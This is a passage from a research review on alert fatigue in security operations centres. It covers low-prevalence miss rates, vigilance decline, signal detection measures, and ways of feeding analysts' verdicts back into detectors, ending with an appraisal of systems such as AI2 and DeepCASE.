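In Layman and Roden's harder condition, one alert in seven was true, but real queues can have a far smaller share of true alerts. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, although each person in that condition would have seen only about three. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely people are to miss the ones that get through.

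Psychologists have studied the same effect for two decades in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that in the original laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

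Filtering can still make sense despite these figures. In 1,000 searches, a 7% miss rate on 500 targets means 35 misses, while a 30% miss rate on ten targets means three. Adding false alerts does harm when the number of true ones hardly changes, as happens when a team lowers its threshold. In the threshold example, the strict setting produced 14 true alerts in a queue of 114, and the loose setting produced 19 in a queue of 2,019. If reviewers read everything but missed true alerts at the rates in Wolfe's study, they would catch about 12 under the strict setting and 13 under the loose one, losing most of the benefit of the five extra true alerts.

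A reviewer might miss more true alerts by becoming worse at telling them from false ones, or by demanding more evidence before calling an alert true. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of true alerts that a reviewer flags and F the share of false ones. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. d′ measures how well the reviewer tells true alerts from false ones, and c, the criterion, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging an alert. Someone who flags 84% of true alerts and 16% of false ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If c rises to 0.5 and d′ stays the same, the reviewer flags 69% of true alerts and 7% of false ones, so the share of true alerts missed nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%.

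*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a standardised difference of 1.80), while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, measured by d′, barely changed (0.13, not significant). The direction of the shift looks solid, but its size may be exaggerated, since small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

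The shift was larger in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Analysts seldom get feedback this quickly, so many laboratory studies probably overstate the effect for them. Giving reviewers immediate feedback on each alert could also make them miss more real problems.

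The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one improved detection. That remedy mixed short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms.

### Attention over a long watch

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, asked 24 volunteers at an American air force base to watch a scrolling list of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. The volunteers caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts for work like this. Their advice applies better to watching a live display than to working through a queue of alerts,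 because the volunteers had three seconds to respond to each match and an alert in a queue usually waits longer.

The same experiment varied the pace of the updates and how often they contained a match. At eight updates a minute, people caught about 89% of matches whether 5% or 20% of the updates contained one. At 16 updates a minute, they caught 77% of the common matches and only 56% of the rare ones. With six people in each condition, this interaction between pace and rarity fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that reviewers are most likely to miss rare threats when they are also rushed. Sawyer and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by setting off many easily dismissed alerts, so that real attacks make up a smaller share of what reviewers see.

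People may miss rare targets partly because their attention declines when they seldom find one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds wandered. In most of their analyses, rarity had little remaining effect once they accounted for mind wandering, although they still think it has some direct effect.

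The participants whose minds wandered made more false alarms. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people only become more cautious, since a stricter criterion should reduce false alarms. If the same is true of analysts, boredom makes them miss more real threats and also escalate more harmless alerts, and asking them to escalate more freely would not fix their judgment.

### Why the experiments disagree

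Layman and Roden found no significant loss of detection, while Rosso and colleagues found a large loss for one of two attacks. Sawyer and Hancock found that people did significantly worse when attacks were very rare. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the experiments were designed. Layman and Roden's participants had no time limit and had to judge every alert, so overload could hardly cause a miss. Rosso's teams could run out of time before they reached the one alert that mattered.

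The experiments also differed in how rare the threats were. The visual-search results would predict only a modest shift towards dismissing alerts when one alert in seven is true and reviewers get no feedback. Layman and Roden's averages are consistent with that. The group with 86% false alerts escalated a smaller share of both the true and the false alerts, d′ was nearly the same in both groups (roughly 1.2 and 1.4), and c was slightly higher in the 86% group. With 51 people, a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

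When most alerts in a queue are false, reviewers seem to lose time first. They miss more true alerts when they can't get to every alert, or when true alerts fall to around one in a hundred. Many security queues meet both conditions.

### Lost trust and reliability matching

When people can't easily check an alert, they have to rely on the detector's record. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. Layman and Roden cite later experiments in which people who were told an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time followed it at roughly those rates.

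Matching the response rate to the share of true alerts is a bad strategy for rare threats. At the middle setting in the earlier example, 18 of 1,018 alerts are true, or 1.8%. At the costs assumed there, every alert is worth opening. But a reviewer who couldn't tell true alerts from false ones and acted on 1.8% of them would open only about 18 and find an average of 0.3 true alerts.

When people have the means to check an unreliable alarm, they tend to investigate it more often and take longer over it, which may be another reason why Layman and Roden's 86% group was slow. That group also didn't match its escalations to the share of alerts that were true. It escalated about 29% of its alerts, roughly twice that share, and one member said they escalated doubtful cases so as not to let a threat through. When the information needed for checking is missing, people drift towards accepting every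 alarm or ignoring them all. Anthropic has studied a related problem in people who approve an AI agent's commands.

Distrust also affects what organisations let their tools do. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because a false alert could trigger one and interrupt the business. A human reviewer therefore has to decide how to respond.

### What short sessions with students cannot show

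Most of Layman and Roden's participants finished in under 20 minutes, and the slowest took 31. In the air force experiment, attention didn't decline in the first 30 minutes, so Layman and Roden's experiment could hardly have found a decline. It certainly couldn't show what months of false alerts do to someone's trust in a tool. Participants in experiments also expect something to happen. Rosso and colleagues told their students that there would be at least one attack, whereas an analyst on a night shift doesn't know whether there will be any.

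Students and working analysts also have different incentives. Students have no backlog, and Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts partly by how many alerts they close. This rewards quick dismissals in a way that neither experiment did.

It is less clear how much the students' inexperience matters. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how rarity affected them, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect. But in *Hip fracture or not?*, an experiment with medical practitioners reading X-rays, specialists became more cautious about reporting fractures when fractures were rare, while non-specialists reported them more readily. If security work is similar, students could err in the opposite direction from experienced analysts.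 However, many centres give triage to their newest staff, so students may not be bad stand-ins for the people who see alerts first.

### Unread alerts at work

Surveys of working analysts mostly measure overload. Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, ran the largest recent one, which covered 1,450 security professionals. Techzine, a Dutch technology news site, reported the results in February 2026. Respondents said 63% of their alerts went unhandled. They reported 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024, but still spent an average of two and a half hours a day on triage. Some 69% worried every week that a real threat was hidden among the alerts, and 44% said they were losing the struggle to pick out the real ones.

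Vectra has launched an AI product to combat alert fatigue, so it has a reason to publicise figures like these. Its daily figure is about 30 times the median of roughly 100 alerts per organisation cited earlier, though a few very large companies could raise an average well above the median. A team may also deliberately leave its lowest-priority alerts alone, as it should if it has ranked them well, so "unhandled" alerts are not necessarily missed threats.

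Vendor-independent evidence is scarcer and more mixed. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of 20 practitioners agreed that most detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. However, the analysts and managers whom Kokulu and colleagues (2019) interviewed did not consider false positives a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suspected that some of the confusion arose because the term "false positive" also covers benign triggers. Neither team measured how many true alerts the analysts missed.

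The Target breach is the best-known case of a true alert that did not stop an attack. Target had installed a $1.6 million detection tool months earlier. The tool rated the malware as high risk and could have deleted it automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

People often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, but it is hard to say which kind. Overload and rarity didn't stop the reviewers in Bangalore from picking out the right alert and passing it on. Nobody in Minneapolis acted on it, perhaps because the staff were too busy or didn't trust a new tool. Alahmadi and colleagues lean towards distrust, but they say only that the alert might have met with scepticism. Neither more analysts in Bangalore nor a more sensitive detector would have helped.

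## How does a reviewer's verdict change what is flagged next?

A verdict on one alert affects later alerts only if the organisation uses it to change something. The crudest change is an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising alerts in one specified circumstance. The organisation can also use verdicts to move the alert threshold, change how much weight each detector gets, train a second model that filters or ranks alerts, or add to a detector's stored examples of normal behaviour. Researchers have tested most of these methods on public data sets and found large gains, but in nearly all of those tests a program replaced the reviewer and always gave the correct answer.

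### Exclusions

An exclusion needs only one verdict, takes effect at once and leaves a record that anyone can read. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes an exclusion for a factory's Jacquard loom, a machine that weaves patterned fabric. The team used four detectors to monitor the loom's electrical readings, which fell to near zero whenever it stood idle. Detectors of this kind tend to flag such a change even though nothing is broken, so the team wrote a rule that recognises the idle state and suppresses alerts while it lasts.

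That rule covers only idle periods. In the impossible-travel example, tagging the company's VPN doesn't stop alerts about employees whose mobile carrier connects them through another country. Each cause of false alerts needs its own exclusion, so exclusions tend to accumulate. They also suppress other alerts in the same circumstances, such as one for a fault that appears only while the loom is idle.

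### Moving the threshold

A system can use verdicts to adjust its alert threshold, raising it after a run of false alerts and lowering it after a missed threat. But a short run of false alerts may be luck, and raising the threshold in response can leave it far too high. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) presents a method that moves the threshold only as far as the verdicts justify.

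One of the paper's examples is a system that reads brain scans. It can classify the kinds of scan in its training data, but it should send unusual ones to an expert. In the paper, a familiar scan is "positive", so the false-positive rate is the share of unusual scans that the system passes as familiar. In this report's terms, these are missed detections, which raise no alert. The user sets a limit on that share, and the limit was 5% in the tests.

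At the start the expert reviews everything. As verdicts come in, the system estimates what share of the unusual scans would go unflagged at each possible threshold, and adds a safety margin for the uncertainty in the estimate. It then picks the least sensitive threshold that satisfies:

estimated share missed + margin ≤ 5%

Suppose a threshold appears to miss 3% of unusual scans. The system can't use that threshold while the margin of error is four percentage points, but it can once further verdicts have cut the margin to two. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of unusual scans found, so halving it takes about four times as many.

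Even after the threshold has moved, the expert checks a random 20% of the scans that raise no alert, because the system would otherwise get no information about its misses. Each unusual scan found this way counts five times in the estimate, to make up for the 80% that nobody checks.

On simulated data and image benchmarks, the method kept misses at or below 5%, whereas a version without the margin exceeded that limit. For these tests, Vishwakarma and colleagues used a narrower margin, tuned by simulation, because the one they proved safe can be too cautious in practice.

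The drawback is how long the expert has to review everything before the threshold can move at all.

| Share of items that are unusual | Items reviewed before the threshold first moves |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

In every row, the expert had seen about 354 unusual items. If the pattern held at 20 harmful events in a million, reviewers would have to examine nearly 18 million events. A team that handles 150 a day would need more than 300 years. The method is more realistic for a queue that another detector has already narrowed. In the loose queue from the threshold example, 19 of 2,019 alerts were true, so the same team would need about 250 days. The 5% limit would then apply only to threats that had reached the queue.

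The guarantee also assumes that the kinds of unusual items don't change. If attackers change their methods, old verdicts give a misleading estimate, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the most recent ones. Using fewer verdicts reveals the change sooner, but it keeps the margin from getting very small. The most cautious response to a change is to start again and send everything to the expert.

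### Reweighting the detectors

Moving the threshold leaves the order of the alerts unchanged. Many systems add up the scores of several detectors, and verdicts can change that order by changing each detector's weight. Equal weights are often a poor choice. On the loom data, the area under the curve was 0.98 for the best of the four detectors but 0.46, 0.12 and 0.08 for the others, so the last two usually scored faults lower than normal operation.

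*Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that starts with equal weights on a large set of simple detectors. The system shows the user the highest-scoring item, records the verdict and recalculates the weights from all the verdicts so far. It looks for weights that put confirmed anomalies in the top 3% of scores and harmless items below it, with a penalty for moving far from equal weights. If every verdict so far is "harmless", the system uses the item at the edge of the top 3% in place of a confirmed anomaly. It can therefore learn from harmless verdicts alone, which is useful in security work, where a reviewer may dismiss dozens of alerts before finding a real one.

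With 60 to 100 verdicts on each of eight public data sets, the reweighted system always found more anomalies than the same detectors with fixed weights. A follow-up, *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017), applied the method to detectors built from decision trees.

Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (2018), replaced the full recalculation with one small step after each verdict. Suppose detectors A and B have equal weights. They score alert X at 0.9 and 0.2 and alert Y at 0.3 and 0.8, so both alerts total 0.55. A reviewer judges X harmless, and the system subtracts 0.2 times X's scores from the weights:

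- A: 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32
- B: 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.46

It then divides both weights by their total, 0.78, so that they again sum to one.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Alert X | Alert Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After subtracting | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| After rescaling | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Detector A was mostly responsible for the false alert, so it loses more weight, and Y moves ahead of X. Any other alert that depends mainly on A also drops, including an attack that only A detected. If the reviewer had judged X harmful, the system would have increased the weights instead, including A's.

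Siddiqui and colleagues don't rescale the weights, and only stop them from going below zero. Rescaling makes no difference to a reviewer who always takes the top alert, since Y scores higher than X either way. It matters when the system uses a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Y raises an alert only if the weights are rescaled. Without rescaling, a long series of "harmless" verdicts could gradually stop the system from raising any alerts.

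The tests used an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees in which unusual items separate from the rest after a few splits. Each branch has its own weight, so a verdict mainly affects items that follow the same branches. On some benchmarks, feedback more than doubled the rate at which the reviewer found anomalies, but on one family of data sets the simpler version of the method did slightly worse than using no feedback.

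More data came from logs of a DARPA exercise in which a team of authorised attackers broke into three computers. The "items" were programs, files and network connections.

| Computer | Malicious items | Average reviews to find the first, without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 of 137,000 | 43 | 3 |
| 2 | 51 of 372,000 | 62 | 8 |
| 3 | 51 of 78,000 | 41 | 21 |

These savings are useful because finding one malicious item gives an analyst a place to start tracing the rest of the attack. But most of the malicious items had still not turned up after 500 reviews, because many behaved much like normal ones. With only three computers, it is also hard to say how large the savings would usually be.

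Harmless and harmful verdicts both helped. On three benchmarks that Siddiqui and colleagues examined more closely, harmless verdicts alone generally beat no feedback. Harmful verdicts alone sometimes started more slowly but ended up ahead, probably because finding one anomaly helps the system find others like it. Some versions of the method don't use harmful verdicts. In the version described in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019), which searches astronomical data for unusual objects, the model changes only when the expert rejects a candidate.

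People can also set the weights by hand. Risca and colleagues let engineers adjust or remove detectors and edit the rules that explained their alerts. Automatic weighting and filtering had already brought the combined system's area under the curve to 0.995, compared with 0.977 for the best single detector, before the engineers edited anything. The loom had only three faulty episodes, too few to measure what the engineers' edits added.

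### A second model that learns from past verdicts

A team can leave the detector unchanged and train another model to predict reviewers' verdicts on its alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes such a model, which ranks alerts for analysts and can make some triage decisions itself. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish such filtering from tuning the detector. A filter can remove or reorder alerts, but it can't recover threats the detector missed.

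Splunk's *Reduce False Alerts* explains how such a filter works in one of the company's security products. The filter converts the text of each alert into a list of numbers, so that similar alerts get similar lists. Every night it compares new alerts with those that analysts have tagged as false positives. If the similarity is above 0.99, a cut-off the customer can change, it tags the new alert as a false positive too.

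In Splunk's demonstration, an analyst tagged one alert as false on the first day, and over the next two weeks the filter tagged 37 of the 49 alerts in the same category. All 49 were artificial false alerts, so the demonstration shows how much work the filter could save but not whether it would also tag a real attack. That seems possible, because the filter has only examples of false alerts and none of attacks. As a precaution, the product leaves tagged alerts visible. The filter can't learn from removed tags, so an analyst who changes their mind has to remove every copied tag by hand.

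Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, built a filter that learns from both true and false alerts. It starts as a model trained on old alerts, 100 of them true, and monitors its own scores for shifts. After a shift, it sends a batch of alerts to the reviewer, and once it has 32 new verdicts, it adds decision trees to the model.

On two public data sets in which about 1% of alerts were true, PACT produced 43% and 21% fewer false positives, respectively, than the same model without updates. It needed about a quarter and a fifth as many verdicts, respectively, as a system that updated on a fixed schedule with randomly chosen alerts. However, its detection rate was about ten percentage points lower, measured over the periods that contained attacks.

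A stricter threshold would also reduce both false positives and detections, even without reviewers' verdicts. When the team tried one without any updates, false positives fell further than with PACT, but the detection rate on one data set dropped by 55 points. PACT's trade-off was much less drastic, though under the cost rule, losing one detection in ten could still outweigh all the reviews it saved.

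### Correcting the stored examples of normal

Some detectors store examples of normal behaviour and score each new item by its distance from the nearest ones. A reviewer's verdict can change the store directly, with no retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tests this on photographs of manufactured goods. The detector divides each photo into 784 patches and scores it by the patch farthest from the stored normal patches. If it flags a toothbrush with no defects, the inspector marks the photo "normal" and its patches are added to the store. Similar toothbrushes immediately get lower scores.

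With a store built from the full training set, corrections that added every patch significantly improved the results for four of 15 product types and significantly worsened them for another four. Abbas and colleagues therefore added a filter that admits a patch only if it is farther from the store than a typical normal patch is. With the filter, the same four types improved by about 0.05 to 0.10 in area under the curve, and only one type was significantly worse.

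Corrections helped most when the detector had few training photos. When it started with only ten normal photos per product, corrections significantly improved results for 12 of the 15 product types and harmed none. In the median case, they closed 66% of the gap to a detector trained on the full set. Results varied a lot between products. The score for metal nuts rose from 0.68 to 0.93, slightly above the fully trained detector's, while the score for capsules reached only 0.70 after 80 reviews, compared with 0.94 for the fully trained detector.

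Correcting missed defects didn't work. Deleting the stored normal patches closest to a missed defect had almost no effect, and when Abbas and colleagues targeted the deletions more precisely, the area under the curve for toothbrushes fell from 0.81 to about 0.55. The detector misses a defect because the defect resembles normal examples, so deleting those examples makes good products look suspicious too. Adding a separate store of known defects also made results much worse for two of the three products tested.

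These tests probably underestimate the review effort. The simulation used the true labels to pick out the detector's mistakes and showed the reviewer only those. A real inspector would also have to go through the correctly flagged defects to find the false alarms.

The simulated inspector also never made mistakes, whereas the volunteers in Layman and Roden's experiment misjudged about a quarter of their alerts. Marking a single defective product as normal could add as many as 784 bad patches to a store that began with 78, so the method is most vulnerable to errors in the setting where it helps most.

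### Which alerts should the reviewer see?

All these methods depend on which items get a verdict. Das et al. and Siddiqui et al. always show the reviewer the highest-scoring item. The reviewer would normally look at that item first anyway, so the verdict requires no extra work.

*Active Anomaly Detection via Ensembles* (2018) argues that asking reviewers to label the highest-scoring items is a good choice when a system averages many detectors, although in most machine learning it is more efficient to label the items a model is least sure about. The average is usually a decent guide, so the detectors' weights need only a small correction, which verdicts on the highest-scoring items provide efficiently. But on one of Das and colleagues' data sets, a rival method found fewer anomalies when it showed the top item than when it chose items using both uncertainty and how the data clustered.

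When threats are rare, nearly all of the most uncertain alerts, those closest to the threshold, are harmless. If reviewers see only these alerts, the model may get hardly any new examples of real threats. PACT therefore takes half of each batch from around the threshold and half from the top of the ranking.

The order in which a reviewer sees items sometimes hardly matters. Abbas and colleagues compared a random order with showing the most uncertain mistakes first and found no significant difference in the final results for any product. In most cases, the reviewer got through all the mistakes either way. But when a security team can read only a small part of its queue, the order determines which alerts it reads.

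None of these choices helps with threats that raise no alert, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also have the expert check random cases below the threshold. Most teams would probably do well to review mainly the highest-ranked alerts, add some from near the threshold to improve the model, and reserve a small random sample for finding missed threats.

### Learning when to defer to a person

A system can also learn from verdicts which decisions to leave to people, an approach called learning to defer. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the aim as minimizing the total cost of errors, including the machine's errors on the cases it decides and the person's on the rest.

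If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a model should defer to reviewers when they are more likely than it is to be right, rather than whenever it is uncertain. Suppose it gives an alert an 80% chance of being harmless. It should defer if reviewers are right about 95% of such alerts, but classify the alert itself if they are right about only 70%.

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, designed a system called L2DHF that keeps learning from analysts while in use. It handles each alert in three steps:

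1. A model gives the alert a priority, such as critical, high or low.
2. The system looks for a matching alert that an analyst has already judged. If there is one, the new alert gets the analyst's priority and the process ends.
3. Otherwise a second program either accepts the model's priority or defers to an analyst. It learns by trial and error, using the analysts' verdicts to improve its later choices.

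The lookup in the second step works rather like an automatic exclusion. It saves the analyst from judging the same alert twice, but it also repeats a wrong verdict every time a matching alert arrives.

L2DHF was tested on two public data sets of network attacks. Its accuracy on critical alerts was 13–16% higher than the comparison systems' on the first data set and 60–67% higher on the second. It also deferred 37% fewer alerts on the first and wrongly prioritised 98% fewer high-priority alerts on the second. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues point out that the feedback was simulated and the accuracy measure was nonstandard, so these percentages can't be compared with the results of other methods.

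Most learning-to-defer methods assume that reviewers are always available and equally reliable, which is unrealistic for a busy operations centre. Several recent papers relax one of these assumptions. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that divides cases among several reviewers without exceeding anyone's workload, and lets a miss count for more than a false alarm. It can learn each reviewer's error rate from cases that only one person judged. Many earlier methods needed every reviewer to judge every training case, which few organisations could manage.

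In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a system decides which alerts to defer to human experts, and the penalty for deferring depends on how busy the experts are. The system learns from their verdicts, which arrive late and cover only the alerts it deferred. If it wrongly stops deferring one type of alert, it won't get the verdicts that would correct the mistake.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) deals with reviewers whose accuracy changes over time, for example because they are tired. Its system checks how a reviewer did on recent cases before sending another. That record may be hard to get in security work, where it can take weeks to learn whether a dismissed alert was real.

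### What a verdict form should record

Many of these algorithms accept only two answers, normal or anomalous, and Splunk's filter accepts only "false positive". A form limited to those options omits information that an organisation needs to apply the verdict properly.

| Method | What it needs from the verdict |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | The reason, the exact circumstance and an end date |
| Threshold | Harmful or harmless, the score, and whether the item was an alert or part of a random check |
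| Reweighting | Harmful or harmless, and each detector's score at the time |
| Second model | Verdicts on both true and false alerts, and a way to withdraw them |
| Stored examples | A confident judgement that the item is normal |
| Learning to defer | Who judged the alert and when, and what later turned out to be true |

The form should separate false alarms from benign triggers because they need different fixes. If alert X in the worked example came from an authorised break-in test, a verdict of "harmless" would reduce detector A's weight even though A had correctly detected the activity. A benign trigger should normally lead to an exclusion and no change to the weights, while a false alarm is good evidence for reweighting.

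Reviewers also need to be able to answer "unsure". Without that option they have to guess, and the system treats the guess as fact. An unsure verdict should not change the weights or the stored examples. Abbas and colleagues suggest testing an option like this, which would pass the case to someone else without making a correction. For threshold estimates, though, someone more experienced has to resolve the unsure cases from the random checks. These may well include the subtlest threats, so leaving them out would make the detector appear to miss fewer threats than it does.

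A recorded reason makes a verdict reusable. A verdict of "harmless" closes only one alert, but if the reviewer adds "because this address belongs to our VPN", a colleague knows what to exclude and when to remove the exclusion. Reasons also let a team find and reverse verdicts based on the same mistake. A reviewer who handles 12 alerts an hour has five minutes for each, so the form for recording verdicts has to be short. The software can record the scores, the threshold, the time and the reviewer's name, so the reviewer only has to choose one of four verdicts (real threat, false alarm, benign trigger or unsure) and pick a reason from a list.

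## How much has feedback improved systems in use?

Most of the gains in the previous section came from tests on public data in which a program simulated the reviewer. There is much less evidence from working systems. In their May 2026 survey of AI alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues counted 87 core studies and found production evidence in only nine. The clearest comparison comes from a year of Google's logs, where a detector retrained on analysts' verdicts produced 72% fewer false positives and found more attacks. Other reported figures usually combine the effect of verdicts with the effect of grouping similar alerts. Hardly anyone has measured missed threats in a live system.

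### What counts as production evidence

Ndichu and colleagues graded the studies by where their evidence came from.

| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed test on production data, with analysts involved | 6 |
| Production evidence from a vendor or a preprint | 2 |
| Measurement of a working system, with nothing changed | 1 |
| Public benchmarks or detailed simulations | 65 |
| Small or synthetic data, or no numerical results | 13 |

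Three of the nine production studies have little to do with feedback. One is the analysis of the Illinois alert log by Yang and colleagues, and the other two are studies of analysts who used language models as assistants. Members of the survey team co-wrote four of the remaining six. Colleagues who hadn't worked on those four papers graded them, but no second person graded the studies independently.

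The top grade is also looser than its description, since one of the six studies replayed recorded events and used the recorded labels as the analysts' answers. Real alerts make a better test than invented ones, but a replay can't show how reviewers behave once their queue changes. Ndichu and colleagues say that the grades describe the setting the evidence came from, not the merit of the study. They also found very few negative results in the literature, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical team would get.

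Ndichu and colleagues found that the feedback loop from analysts' verdicts to detector settings is only partly built. Several systems record analysts' decisions and use them to filter later alerts, but don't change the detector itself. Some commercial products do pass information back to the detector, but their vendors keep the tuning logic secret. Ndichu and colleagues think the field still lacks an auditable method for turning confirmed false positives into new detector settings without gradually silencing the detector or giving attackers a blind spot to exploit.

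Only seven of the 87 studies were classed as having people and software adapt to each other. Even that count seems too high, because it includes the Dutch student experiment by Rosso and colleagues, which compared two fixed sets of rules.

### Four systems and their tests

Four systems have reasonably detailed published tests. *AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that gives an analyst a daily list of suspicious website users and learns from the answers. In *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022), reviewers label groups of similar events instead of single ones. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining detectors at Google on the outcomes of investigations. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* describes a system that the security company Sophos uses to close alerts its analysts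 would probably dismiss.

| System | Setting | Live or replay | Compared with | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | One web platform, 12 weeks | Replay | The same detectors without feedback | Counted, if somebody had reported the attack |
| DeepCASE | 20 organisations, five months | Replay | Other ways to shorten the queue | Counted against operators' recorded labels |
| Google's framework | One company, 20 months live and a year of logs | Both | Live: nothing. Replay: the same model without retraining | Total not measured |
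| AACT | A security provider's customers, six months | Live | Nothing | Estimated from spot checks |

Neither of the two live trials had a comparison group.

### More attacks found for the same effort

AI2 scores a website's users every day and gives an analyst a list of cases to investigate. Half of the list comes from anomaly detectors and half from a model trained on the analyst's verdicts so far. Veeramachaneni and colleagues ran it on 3.6 billion log lines that contained 318 reported attacks linked to individual users. In the main test, the analyst could investigate 100 cases a day.

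| Version | Attacks caught, out of 318 |
|---|---|
| Outlier detectors only | 42 |
| With feedback, starting from no labelled attacks | 143 |
| With feedback, starting from 28 days of older labels | 211 |

The first two versions used the same outlier detectors and number of reviews, so the 101 extra attacks caught are a fair measure of what the verdicts added. With the older labels, the system caught another 68, probably because they gave the model a better start. By the last week, the area under the curve was almost the same with them (0.946) as without them (0.940). The version that started without labels still missed 175 attacks over the 12 weeks, half of them in the final week.

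The paper also reports a fivefold cut in false positives, mainly because the list of cases to review was a fifth as long. In the last week, AI2 caught 87% of attacks with a list of 200 a day and wrongly listed 4.4% of harmless cases. The outlier detectors alone caught 74% with a list of 1,000 and wrongly listed about 22%. Nearly everything on either list was harmless, so lists of equal length would have contained almost the same number of false positives. Feedback still saved work, because analysts who used the feedback version could find more attacks with a fifth of the reviews.

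Veeramachaneni and colleagues call the 12 weeks both a "deployment" and a "simulation", but the comparison only makes sense as a replay, because it runs several versions over the same period. The comparison also counts any unreported attack as harmless. This may favour the feedback version, which learned to find the kinds of attack that people had reported. The outlier detectors got no credit for finding anything else. Most of the authors worked for PatternEx, a security company, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

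### How much of the reduction comes from grouping?

DeepCASE reports a 90.53% cut in reviewers' workload. The system groups security events together if similar events came before them on the same machine. A reviewer checks ten examples from each group, and the verdict applies to the whole group and to later events that match it.

Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE, a system that groups security events for review, on 10.5 million events. It sorted 94% of the first month's two million events into 1,642 groups. Checking ten examples from each group takes 16,420 reviews, and about 111,000 events that didn't fit a group needed individual reviews. The total is about 127,000 reviews, 94% fewer than if every event were reviewed. The system had no earlier verdicts to learn from that month, so the whole reduction came from grouping.

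Over the next four months, the system could match 87% of events to groups that already had a verdict, and the total reduction in workload was 91%. Many monitoring products offer a much simpler method, which is to show a repeated event once and hold back the repeats for a set time. With that time set to a day, the simpler method cut the workload by 88% without learning anything.

The 91% also assumes that the events DeepCASE labelled automatically required no work. About 164,000 of those events got one of the two highest risk labels, though most were harmless. If somebody had opened each of these high-risk events, the reduction in work would have been about 88%, the same as for the simple method.

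DeepCASE did much better on missed threats. The simple method rated 1.34% of events as less risky than they were, whereas DeepCASE underrated only 47 of about 6.1 million. Most of these events were harmless and could hardly be underrated, so the 35,000 or so events of medium risk or higher are more informative. DeepCASE underrated 44 of them, or 0.13%. That is still a very good result, but it was measured against the recorded labels, so the count would not include an attack that the original operators overlooked.

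A separate test measured how much DeepCASE gains from continuing to collect verdicts. Using only the first month's groups, it could handle 87.4% of later events. With monthly, weekly or daily updates, it could handle 93% to 94%, which roughly halved the number of unfamiliar events that reviewers had to check one at a time. The gain came from newly labelled groups. Retraining the underlying neural network didn't help and sometimes made it less confident.

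The AACT paper later tested DeepCASE on alerts from eight simulated networks, where it caught only 67% of the malicious ones. That figure counts every alert DeepCASE left unscored as a miss, although in practice those alerts would go to a person. Excluding them, it caught 93%. The paper was presenting a competing system and left most of DeepCASE's settings at their defaults. Even so, a 7% miss rate is far above the original 0.13%, so the original result may not carry over to other networks.

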